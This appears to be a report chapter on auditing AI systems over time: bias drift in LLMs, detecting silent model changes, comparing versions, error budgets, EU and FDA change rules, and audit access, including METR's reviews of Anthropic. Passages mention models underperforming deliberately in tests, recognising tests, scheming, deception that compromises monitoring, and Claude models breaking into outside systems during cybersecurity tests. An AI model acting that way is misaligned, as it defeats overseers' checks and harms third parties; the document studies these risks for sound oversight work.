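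The evidence for any single change is weaker. Testing nine effects gives nine chances of a false alarm, so Facchini used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence for each effect. Four effects, including the elite premium, passed when every call counted as a separate observation. But calls with the same founder name resemble each other. When Facchini treated the 36 names as the independent units instead, none passed, and the corrected p-value for the elite premium was 0.585. The audit pattern probably changed, but the evidence is too weak to identify with confidence which part did.

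The cause of the difference is also unclear. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain it. But in 2025 Facchini's software did not log which model the server reported using, and OpenAI's usage history no longer reaches back that far. Facchini therefore can't distinguish a change in how OpenAI served GPT-4.1 from an unannounced replacement of the model, and offers version drift only as an interpretation. Facchini also developed the theory after collecting the first two waves, so those data are consistent with it but are not an independent test.

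The five-week repeats give some idea of how much results vary anyway. GPT-4.1's elite premium moved only from 0.37 to 0.38 over that period, a tenth of its change over the year. But the premium for women and two of the origin comparisons changed hardly more over the year than over five weeks. DeepSeek's and Mistral's newer models also showed no change that remained after correction.

The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a change that passed the strict test, although the server reported the same model name in every call. Facchini found signs that the model ran under two different serving conditions during the second run, and with only one repeat can't tell a lasting change from noise. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but this change did not pass the strict test, and the premium had varied almost as much within a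 single run.

### What happened to the other models

By September 2026, Mistral and Google had each retired one of the other three models from 2025, and Together AI had withdrawn the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the service through which Facchini had called it. Facchini compared all four originals with the successors their makers offered.

| Provider | Elite gap, original | Elite gap, successor | d, original | d, successor |
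|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The gaps count a refusal to invest as zero. They also show why an auditor should report more than d. Mistral's d more than doubled even though its gap in euros shrank slightly, because the standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled while its d barely changed.

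Every successor model differed from its predecessor when the nine effects were taken together. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Facchini tested only the OpenAI pair on the same day. The tests of the other pairs were a year apart, so something other than the new model may have caused their differences.

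DeepSeek's bias also took a different form. Among founders who got funding, the elite gap fell from €30,435 to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported a large improvement. But the gap in the share of founders who got any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. Facchini cites an earlier case in which ride-sharing platforms changed what drivers could see about a passenger. Researchers no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but found it in which rides they cancelled afterwards.

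The direction of the elite premium was much more stable than its size. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. In the final wave, with six models and six pitches, it was positive in 35 of 36 combinations and statistically clear in 33; the other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that this bias is shared by a class of models, probably because developers train them on similar data, and proposes auditing a property across successive models instead of one model at a time.

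Such an audit could support a claim about direction, such as that these models tend to favour graduates of famous universities. An investor could act on that without knowing which model comes next. But the lender's claim is about size. The elite premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 across the 16 runs, and if a failure rate also varied fivefold between models, it could be well within the 1% ceiling in one and far above it in the next. The elite premium is also a favourable example for class audits, because Facchini chose it partly for being large and present across models. The premium for French names, by contrast, disappeared from a single model within a year.

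### How much notice providers give

Facchini also read the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The table covers models for general use, not previews.

| Company | Minimum notice in its documentation | What happened to the models in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
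| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: in service, no retirement before September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn in May 2026, notice date unknown |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months' notice; Gemini 3.7 Flash: redirected after 8 weeks in service |

In both cases where Facchini could compare a provider's stated minimum notice with the notice it gave, the provider gave half the minimum. OpenAI's deprecation page confirms this for GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced the model's retirement on 14 October 2026 and will shut it down on 14 January 2027. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no such reason on the page. OpenAI does sometimes keep to its policy, and it gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5.

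Customers have little contractual protection against model changes. None of the contracts Facchini reviewed guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes, and all of them let the provider change or end the service. Notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. For example, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*, but not in its commercial terms. One person coded these documents with help from a language model, and large customers may have negotiated better terms in private.

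People who use a model through a chat app may get less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep them available to software developers.

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for a year, and every notice period stated in the table is shorter than that. Models often don't last much longer than a year. Anthropic has deprecated most of its models around a year after release. If the fictional lender had built its system on GPT-4.1, OpenAI would have announced the model's retirement two weeks after the audited year ended, and the model could be gone before the auditor finished reading the files. A provider that preserves the weights, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes, could still make a later replay possible.

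### How outsiders detect a silent change

An outsider can look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same questions repeatedly and comparing the distribution of its answers over time. One different answer doesn't show that the model has changed, because its answers vary anyway. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a borderline question 60 times out of 100 this week and 35 times out of 100 next week. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can use a permutation test, which involves mixing all 200 answers, dealing them into two random piles of 100, and repeating this thousands of times. The number of "yes" answers in the two piles would differ by 25 or more in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand, so something has probably changed.

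Leshin and colleagues built a monitor on this principle, which sends about 800 short requests for each check. In tests on their own server, it detected a different model, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A small change in temperature took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, the open model Kimi K2 was perfectly stable when hosted by its developer, Moonshot, but at another commercial host, DeepInfra, the monitor signalled a change at nearly every check. A third host, Parasail, confirmed that one alarm had followed a switch of hardware supplier after a machine failed.

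Cheaper methods use more sensitive signals, such as the log probabilities that some services return. These show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token, and they shift slightly when almost anything about the model changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) from 10 providers. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of those changes affected open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details and two did not answer.

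The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. The OpenAI result covers 19 endpoints and 6.9 years of combined observation. If changes at different endpoints were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.43 a year by the rule of three. The monitoring ended in 2025, so the OpenAI result doesn't conflict with the change Facchini found in GPT-4.1 by September 2026.

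Only about a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a method for detecting model changes that needs only text. They look for prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model then makes one of the words much more likely than the other. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a small Mistral model to an entirely different one with about twice as many parameters. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint per year.

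These methods detect changes in output, but not what caused them or whether they matter to the lender. A switch of hardware might set off an alarm without affecting any loan decisions. The methods might also miss a new filter that affects many decisions but reacts only to bank statements, because the response to "x" would stay the same. A provider could also recognise the monitoring requests and answer them differently from the rest. An alarm is a good reason to look at some new loan files, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the old audit result still holds.

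### Detecting a partial substitution

A provider may also replace a model for only some of its requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and says it can result from misconfiguration or cost control as well as deception. Suppose the lender's model is wrong in 0.5% of cases, but a cheaper model that is wrong in 6% of cases handles a tenth of the requests. The overall error rate is 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 6% = 1.05%, just above the ceiling. If the substitution began after the audited year, the auditor's sample would include none of the decisions affected by it.

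Substitution is difficult to prove because honest providers also serve the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default instructions. A test that treats one way of serving as the only correct one may wrongly flag honest providers.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, exploit a difference between these two kinds of variation. Serving choices shift all the answers a little, whereas substitution makes a few answers stand out. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each returned answer is to it:

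z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation of the surprise

The auditor then picks the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero, which removes most of the common shift. The auditor counts the answers with a score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are too many. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose the lowest limit that each configuration would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a batch of 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

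Mei and colleagues tested the method on real endpoints serving two open models. On 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 0.069. They also mixed in answers from other models at a rate of 10%. With 200 requests, the method's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. When they calibrated two earlier tests to tolerate the same honest variation, those tests had zero power in the main comparisons on short answers.

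The method almost entirely missed one deployment of the advertised model's previous release when the answers were long, even when that release supplied a quarter of them. A flag also doesn't prove substitution, since one provider that openly adds its own instructions was flagged in 79% to 99% of audits. The auditor also needs the weights of the advertised model, so for a closed model like the lender's, only the provider or someone it trusts with the weights could run the test.

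## How can evidence be renewed after each change?

The lender's first claim covered one configuration for a whole year. Suppose that from October 2026 the lender or its provider changes the system every month, so that each of twelve versions handles about 16,700 applications. A yearly random sample of 299 files now contains only about 25 decisions by each version. If all 25 are correct, the upper bound on that version's failure rate is

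1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

To lower the bound to 1% for every version, the auditor needs 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean files, which take 897 hours to read instead of 75. Each of the twelve conclusions still has a 5% risk of error, so for 95% confidence in all twelve together, the auditor needs 546 clean files per version, or 6,552 in total.

The auditor can pool the versions if the claim is about the year as a whole. A random sample from the intake register represents all 200,000 decisions, however many versions made them, so 299 clean files would support a 1% ceiling for the year. But the yearly average can hide a bad month. If one month's version was wrong in 6% of cases and the other eleven in 0.2%, the year's failure rate would be 0.68%, which is under the ceiling, although about 1,000 of that month's applicants got a wrong decision.

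Pooling results across versions is harder to defend when someone uses the combined result to describe the version now in service. The auditor then needs evidence that the versions make practically the same decisions. Sometimes the nature of the change is enough to show this. For example, if the system fills in the letter after deciding, a new letter template can't affect whether it declines an application. But the auditor has to measure the effect of an edit to the prompt, because it can change the decision.

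### Comparing two versions on the same files

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, describes a cheaper way to check an update. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the same applications and notes where their decisions differ. Where the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those files can't contribute to a change in the failure rate:

change in failure rate = share of files only the new version gets wrong − share only the old version gets wrong

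The failure rate therefore can't rise by more than the disagreement rate. If the versions disagree rarely enough, nobody has to judge any files.

Suppose the lender runs both versions on 10,000 applications and they disagree on 60. The disagreement rate is 0.6%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.74%, so the same bound limits any rise in the failure rate to 0.74 percentage points. A reviewer can tighten this limit by reading the 60 files, which takes 15 hours. Policy F-2 allows only one right outcome for each file, so exactly one version is right each time. If the new version is wrong on 25 of the files and the old one on 35, the failure rate has probably fallen by 0.1 points, and the upper bound on any rise is about 0.03 points. The auditor would have to read about 33,000 files across two separate random samples to measure the difference as precisely, assuming a failure rate near 0.5%.

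Balachandran's full method uses wider limits that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The auditor can also judge only a random selection of the disagreements, using a model to set each one's chance of being selected. A poor model wastes reviewers' time but doesn't invalidate the result. The guarantee no longer holds if the decision to review a file depends on how it turned out, for example if the lender picks files because the applicants complained.

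Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models, using data with known answers. Most pairs were small classifiers for text, documents or images, and 70 were language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, trained to sort short texts into categories. When the error rate was allowed to rise by one percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of harmless updates ended without anyone judging a case. In the 163 audits where the models disagreed too often for this, the auditor judged a median of 327 cases, compared with 2,906 when judging every case in turn. The method detected a rise of at least two points in 651 of 660 trials, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 trials where the new model was no worse.

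One of the harmful updates, halving the rank of a weight matrix to shrink the model, lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points. An engineer might expect this change to be safe. Storing the weights at lower precision, which also shrinks the model, hardly affected accuracy.

The savings depend on the two versions agreeing on almost all cases. In theory, judging only the disagreements cuts the work about twentyfold if the versions disagree on 5% of cases, and less if they disagree more. For harmless updates to the small classifiers, the typical disagreement rate ranged from almost zero to about 0.3%, depending on the type of update. A new generation of language model will probably disagree with its predecessor much more often.

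### Where the comparison stops working

The guarantee does not cover free-form answers, because two versions of a chatbot will rarely produce identical text, and a judge must decide whether one answer is worse than the other. The lender can use the method because its system either declines an application or passes it.

Randomness adds disagreements even when nothing has changed. Balachandran assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same input, but the lender's system declined one application in only 42 of 50 runs. Two runs of the unchanged system would disagree on that application about 27% of the time. The limit on the failure rate still holds if the auditor compares one run of each version, but chance disagreements may push that limit too high to be useful. The auditor should first run the old version twice to see how often its answers differ.

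Agreement between versions also doesn't show that either is right. If both misread handwritten payslips in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the mistake. A comparison can extend an earlier audit but not replace one, and the earlier audit has to leave room for the error rate to rise. The lender's 299 clean files put the upper bound on that rate at 0.997%, which leaves almost no room below the 1% ceiling. If the auditor starts with 736 clean files instead, the bound is 0.5% with 97.5% confidence. Later versions could then have an error rate up to half a percentage point higher without exceeding the ceiling, and the auditor could allot the remaining 2.5% risk of a wrong conclusion to the comparisons.

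Small performance losses permitted at each update add up, a problem that medical statisticians call bio-creep. If each update may raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, twelve updates could raise it from 0.5% to 1.7% even if the auditor correctly passed every one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the error rate. One error budget for the whole series of updates does not rule out bio-creep, although Balachandran argues that it does. The budget prevents only false verdicts, and a correct verdict still allows a loss just below the limit at each update.

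The auditor can avoid this by comparing each new version with the one in the original audit instead of the version just before it. Suppose that after eleven updates the current version disagrees with the original on 200 of 10,000 applications, and each version is wrong on half of those. With the 2.5% risk divided among eleven comparisons, the upper bound on the rise is about 0.4 percentage points, which keeps the total below 1%. The comparison requires a working copy of the original model or, if the provider has retired it, stored application files and the original's logged decisions.

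The mix of applicants may also change during a comparison. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that an earlier method for controlling errors across updates works only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. When Balachandran made the data drift, the 95% intervals failed to contain the changing value they were estimating in about 6% of runs with gradual drift and 16% with sudden bursts. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced these failures to 0.01% of the shorter periods with gradual drift and 6.5% with sudden bursts.

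### Repeated audits and error budgets

If an auditor runs a full audit after every update, a bad system gets many chances to pass. Suppose the lender's failure rate stays at the threshold the test should reject, and the auditor tests each of twelve versions afresh at a 5% error level. The chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Repeated sampling can also make a good system look bad. If the system's true failure rate were 0.1%, the lender would have only about a 3% chance of getting twelve clean samples of 299 in a row.

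One remedy is to treat the 5% as a budget for the whole series. Under a halving rule, the first audit may use 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however many audits follow. But the sample grows with each audit. At a 1% ceiling, the lender would need 368 clean files for the first audit and 1,126 for the twelfth. Balachandran suggests shares that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which would reduce the twelfth sample to 843. If the auditor knows in advance that there will be twelve audits, an equal split requires fewer files overall, at 546 per audit.

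Alpha-investing, a statistical method, lets the budget recover. The auditor starts with a small amount of permitted error and uses part of it on each test. Only a pass restores some of it. A company whose versions keep passing can therefore continue with samples of ordinary size, while one that keeps failing has to meet a stricter standard each time.

deVadoss compared the methods in simulated series of 24 audits, each with 400 cases and a 5% limit on the failure rate. On average, 70% of the versions had a true failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

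| Rule for the error level | Acceptable versions that passed | Series with at least one false pass | False passes relative to all passes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved after each audit | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% every time | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Because the sample stayed at 400 cases, the halving rule passed almost no acceptable versions after the fifteenth audit. Alpha-investing avoided this, but it did slightly worse than a fixed 5% level on all three measures. Its advantage is that, however many versions are good, it keeps the expected number of false passes below about 5% of one more than the expected number of passes. A fixed 5% level doesn't guarantee this. If every version were at the limit, about one in twenty would pass, and all of those passes would be false.

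deVadoss suggests that regulators may care most about the share of passes that are false. That seems reasonable for a regulator who oversees hundreds of systems. It is less reassuring for the lender's applicants, since one false pass could affect everyone who applies that month. A company could also try to reset its budget by presenting one system as several deployments. deVadoss therefore proposes a single budget for each company, which the company can divide among its systems as it likes.

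### What should trigger a new audit

Auditors need to renew some evidence more often than other evidence. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because attacks, prompting methods and models keep changing. Findings about logging, access controls and monitoring last longer, and findings about who may approve or stop a release last longest. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend annual or semiannual audits for governance and safety culture, reviews triggered by events such as releases and incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of settings and model behaviour.

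| Trigger | What the lender could use it for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Checking each October who approves changes and how staff handle complaints | A new model in November, which nobody would examine for eleven months |
| Material change | Comparing versions after a new model, prompt or document reader | Changes that the provider doesn't announce or that the lender considers minor |
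| Monitoring alarm | Reading new files after an unexplained jump in declines | Errors that leave the monitored figures unchanged |

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until the auditor has investigated. They acknowledge no consensus on how large a change must be to count as material. For the lender, the paired comparison gives a workable definition, because the auditor can set the limit by the number of wrong decisions rather than the number of lines of code changed.

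More frequent audits also take more work. According to Gomez and colleagues, annual audits of high-risk areas are the professional norm, and quarterly ones are rare because each takes weeks of preparation, interviews and follow-up. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If the lender's system changes every month, the version under review would be replaced before the review ended.

Continuous auditing replaces some of this work with automatic checks. The lender's auditor could use software to check each night that the live configuration matches the approved one and that every application in the intake register has an entry in the decision log. The software could also track the decline rate. If the usual rate is 20%, chance alone would rarely move it to 21% in a month with 16,700 applications. But the failure rate can rise while the decline rate stays the same, if the system wrongly declines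 some applicants and wrongly passes as many others. Gomez and colleagues add that such software is expensive to build, handles sensitive data and needs checking itself.

An alarm based on judged decisions is more direct but may come late. In another of deVadoss's simulations, the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, and the monitor raised an alarm after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs. If the lender's reviewers judged 25 files a month, 55 cases would take more than two months.

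Someone also has to decide what happens between an alarm and the next audit. The lender could switch the system off and have loan officers screen every application, but officers make mistakes too and their time costs money. In deVadoss's example, the system now fails in 8% of cases and the human fallback fails in 1%, so switching to the fallback prevents seven failures per hundred cases. Switching is worthwhile only if the extra cost of handling a case by hand is less than 7% of the harm from one failure. A regulator who counts only failures would favour switching the system off whatever the cost.

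### The EU rules on changed systems

The EU's AI Act treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification", and the system must then go through a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If another company makes the modification, that company becomes the provider.

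The lender could assess its own update, so the new assessment would not necessarily be an audit. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, whose text predates the 2026 amendments, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit tools, carry out the assessment without an outside body. The lender might not have to repeat everything, because the EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses for comparison, doesn't require new tests of aspects that a modification leaves unaffected.

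It is hard to tell whether an everyday update counts as a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool for screening job applicants. The retailer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications or lower the shortlist cut-off in a settings menu, or the vendor might replace the underlying model, markedly changing the tool's accuracy. Whether any of these is a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to define that assessment broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

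The concept fits poorly where one system uses another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn when a patient's condition worsens after the operation. The second sets its alarm threshold partly from the first one's score. A planned update makes the risk score more accurate but shifts its scale, so the warning system may perform worse although nobody has changed it, and neither system has been substantially modified on its own.

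deVadoss would treat any change to the recorded configuration as substantial. That rule is easy to apply, but it would require a new assessment whenever the lender corrected a typing error in the prompt. The Act itself makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Their changes don't count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered these changes.

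Providers must also monitor their systems between assessments. *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, in proportion to its risks, to evaluate whether it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. deVadoss objects that the Act never specifies how confident a provider must be in a result or when that result expires. The lender could therefore monitor its system as required without establishing whether the current version is below 1%.

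### Approving changes in advance

Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), manufacturers of medical devices with AI software can submit a plan for future updates with their application to market the device. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects.

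Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Some modifications still require a new application. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

The lender and its auditor could agree on a similar plan before the year begins. The limits below assume that the auditor started with 736 clean files.

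| Change | What the lender's plan requires (invented) |
|---|---|
| New letter template or other change after the decision | An entry in the change history |
| New prompt, model version or document reader | A comparison with the originally audited version on 10,000 recent applications before launch; the change may go ahead if the upper bound on the rise in the failure rate is 0.4 points or less |
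| Change that exceeds this limit | A new random sample, with an error level from the agreed budget |
| Unannounced change by the provider | The same comparison on stored files, and a review of decisions made since the change |
| New version of policy F-2 or a new type of loan | A new claim and a new audit |

The lender can't prevent an unannounced change from reaching applicants, so it makes the comparison after some decisions have gone out. A change to F-2 needs a new audit even if the model stays the same. If the new policy no longer allows the lender to decline an applicant for a single missed payment, decisions that were right in September could be wrong in October.

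## What have real audits been able to see and establish?

The fictional lender let its auditor see its intake register, logs and application files. Few real auditors get that much access. Some can only send questions to a public service, while others read internal documents, interview staff or examine the model.

### What each kind of access permits

Anyone with an account can query a public model, which is how Facchini measured the bias towards elite universities. Auditors cannot use such tests to learn about past decisions or about models that the provider uses only internally. A provider can also let auditors query several versions, read the model's reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Brundage and colleagues consider a version without safeguards necessary for estimating the worst a system could do if its safeguards failed.

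Gomez and colleagues sort a company's internal information into four categories, roughly from the least to the most sensitive.

| Category | Examples | What an auditor can check with it | Main danger if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for which decision | Damage to the company's reputation |
| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a control would work if staff followed it | Attackers learn how to get round the controls |
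| Operational | Interviews, walk-throughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Outsiders learn of weaknesses and past failures |
| Technical | Model weights, system logs, test results | Whether the technical controls work | Theft and misuse of the model |

Auditors can draw some narrow conclusions from procedural information alone. OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models for such capabilities, reviewed how OpenAI had done this. METR could judge the method and recommend improvements without testing the model itself, but such a review can't confirm the results.

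Operational information shows whether practice matches the documents. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures.

Besides testing whether safeguards survive retraining, an auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it deliberately underperforms in tests.

### Four assurance levels for frontier companies

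The scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier AI companies combines access with time and method. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Differences between documents and practice; any concealment |
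| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, internal documents, interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
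| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first level, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this an audit. At the second, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, including repeating a sample of the company's own tests and checking that the tested model is the one customers get. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the others might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

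Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit may correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss an internal model with much broader permissions. A reader who took that finding as a verdict on the whole company would be misled. A company can likewise protect its public interface well but store the model's weights somewhere less secure.

### Secrecy, security and privacy

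The case for deeper access is that a company chooses what it publishes, so outsiders can't tell from a published summary whether it left out unfavourable tests or ran the reported ones under realistic conditions.

Developers still have serious reasons to limit access. Stolen weights would let someone run the model without its safeguards, and a description of the safeguards could help an attacker get past them. An auditor who works for several competitors might carry secrets between them. Privacy law restricts who may see some data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain technical information.

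Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access their task requires. Under their two-tier proposal, generalists get read-only access to policies, governance documents, and staff and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators examine model weights, red-teaming logs and security incidents in a clean room, a computing environment with no connection to outside networks. The company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture there so that evaluators can't export data. For the most sensitive material, evaluators have to come to a secure room at the company's headquarters.

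The company can also limit the time and the number of queries, which reduces the risk that someone will copy large amounts of material. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, read the normally hidden reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini to look for scheming.

Gomez and colleagues want clean rooms to log everything an evaluator does, partly to detect theft. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the company from observing the tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict if the company can read the log, so someone else would need to hold it. Technology that protects both sides exists, but so far Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it only on small systems outside normal service.

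Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate reason. This is harsher than Zhao's rule, under which a claim is undecidable if a record is missing. The harsher rule discourages companies from hiding bad evidence, but it would be unfair to a company that lost a log in a storage failure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic repeatedly with different kinds of access, so its work shows what more access adds. In June 2026, it tested the model Mythos 5 before release through the ordinary programming interface, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were too few and too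 easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR based its conclusion partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

Document reviews test a developer's argument about its model more than they test the model itself. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal material, written answers and interviews. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect the sensitive evidence behind them.

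In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on later evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

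Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes broader claims. Its misalignment section argues from eight main claims, including that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In each of four supporting claims, the report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these claims can justify the stronger wording if they rest on at least partly independent evidence. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, several of the supporting claims could be wrong for the same reason.

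Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

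If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, the favourable conclusion may not hold for a more capable model, even with the same safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had only a report to read, so they could find weak arguments in it but had little means of finding evidence that Anthropic had left out.

METR saw much more for two assessments it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

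The public can check little of this evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR adds that another expert might have interpreted much of this evidence differently. Redaction mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in that report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

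Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies rarely make claims about it that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring it. The August report supports this objection, since "unlikely" and "low" set no threshold that an auditor could test. METR's reviews are perhaps better understood as expert judgements on an argument than as audits of a testable claim.

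### An incident that the company's own search missed

Preparing evidence for an outsider can itself uncover problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

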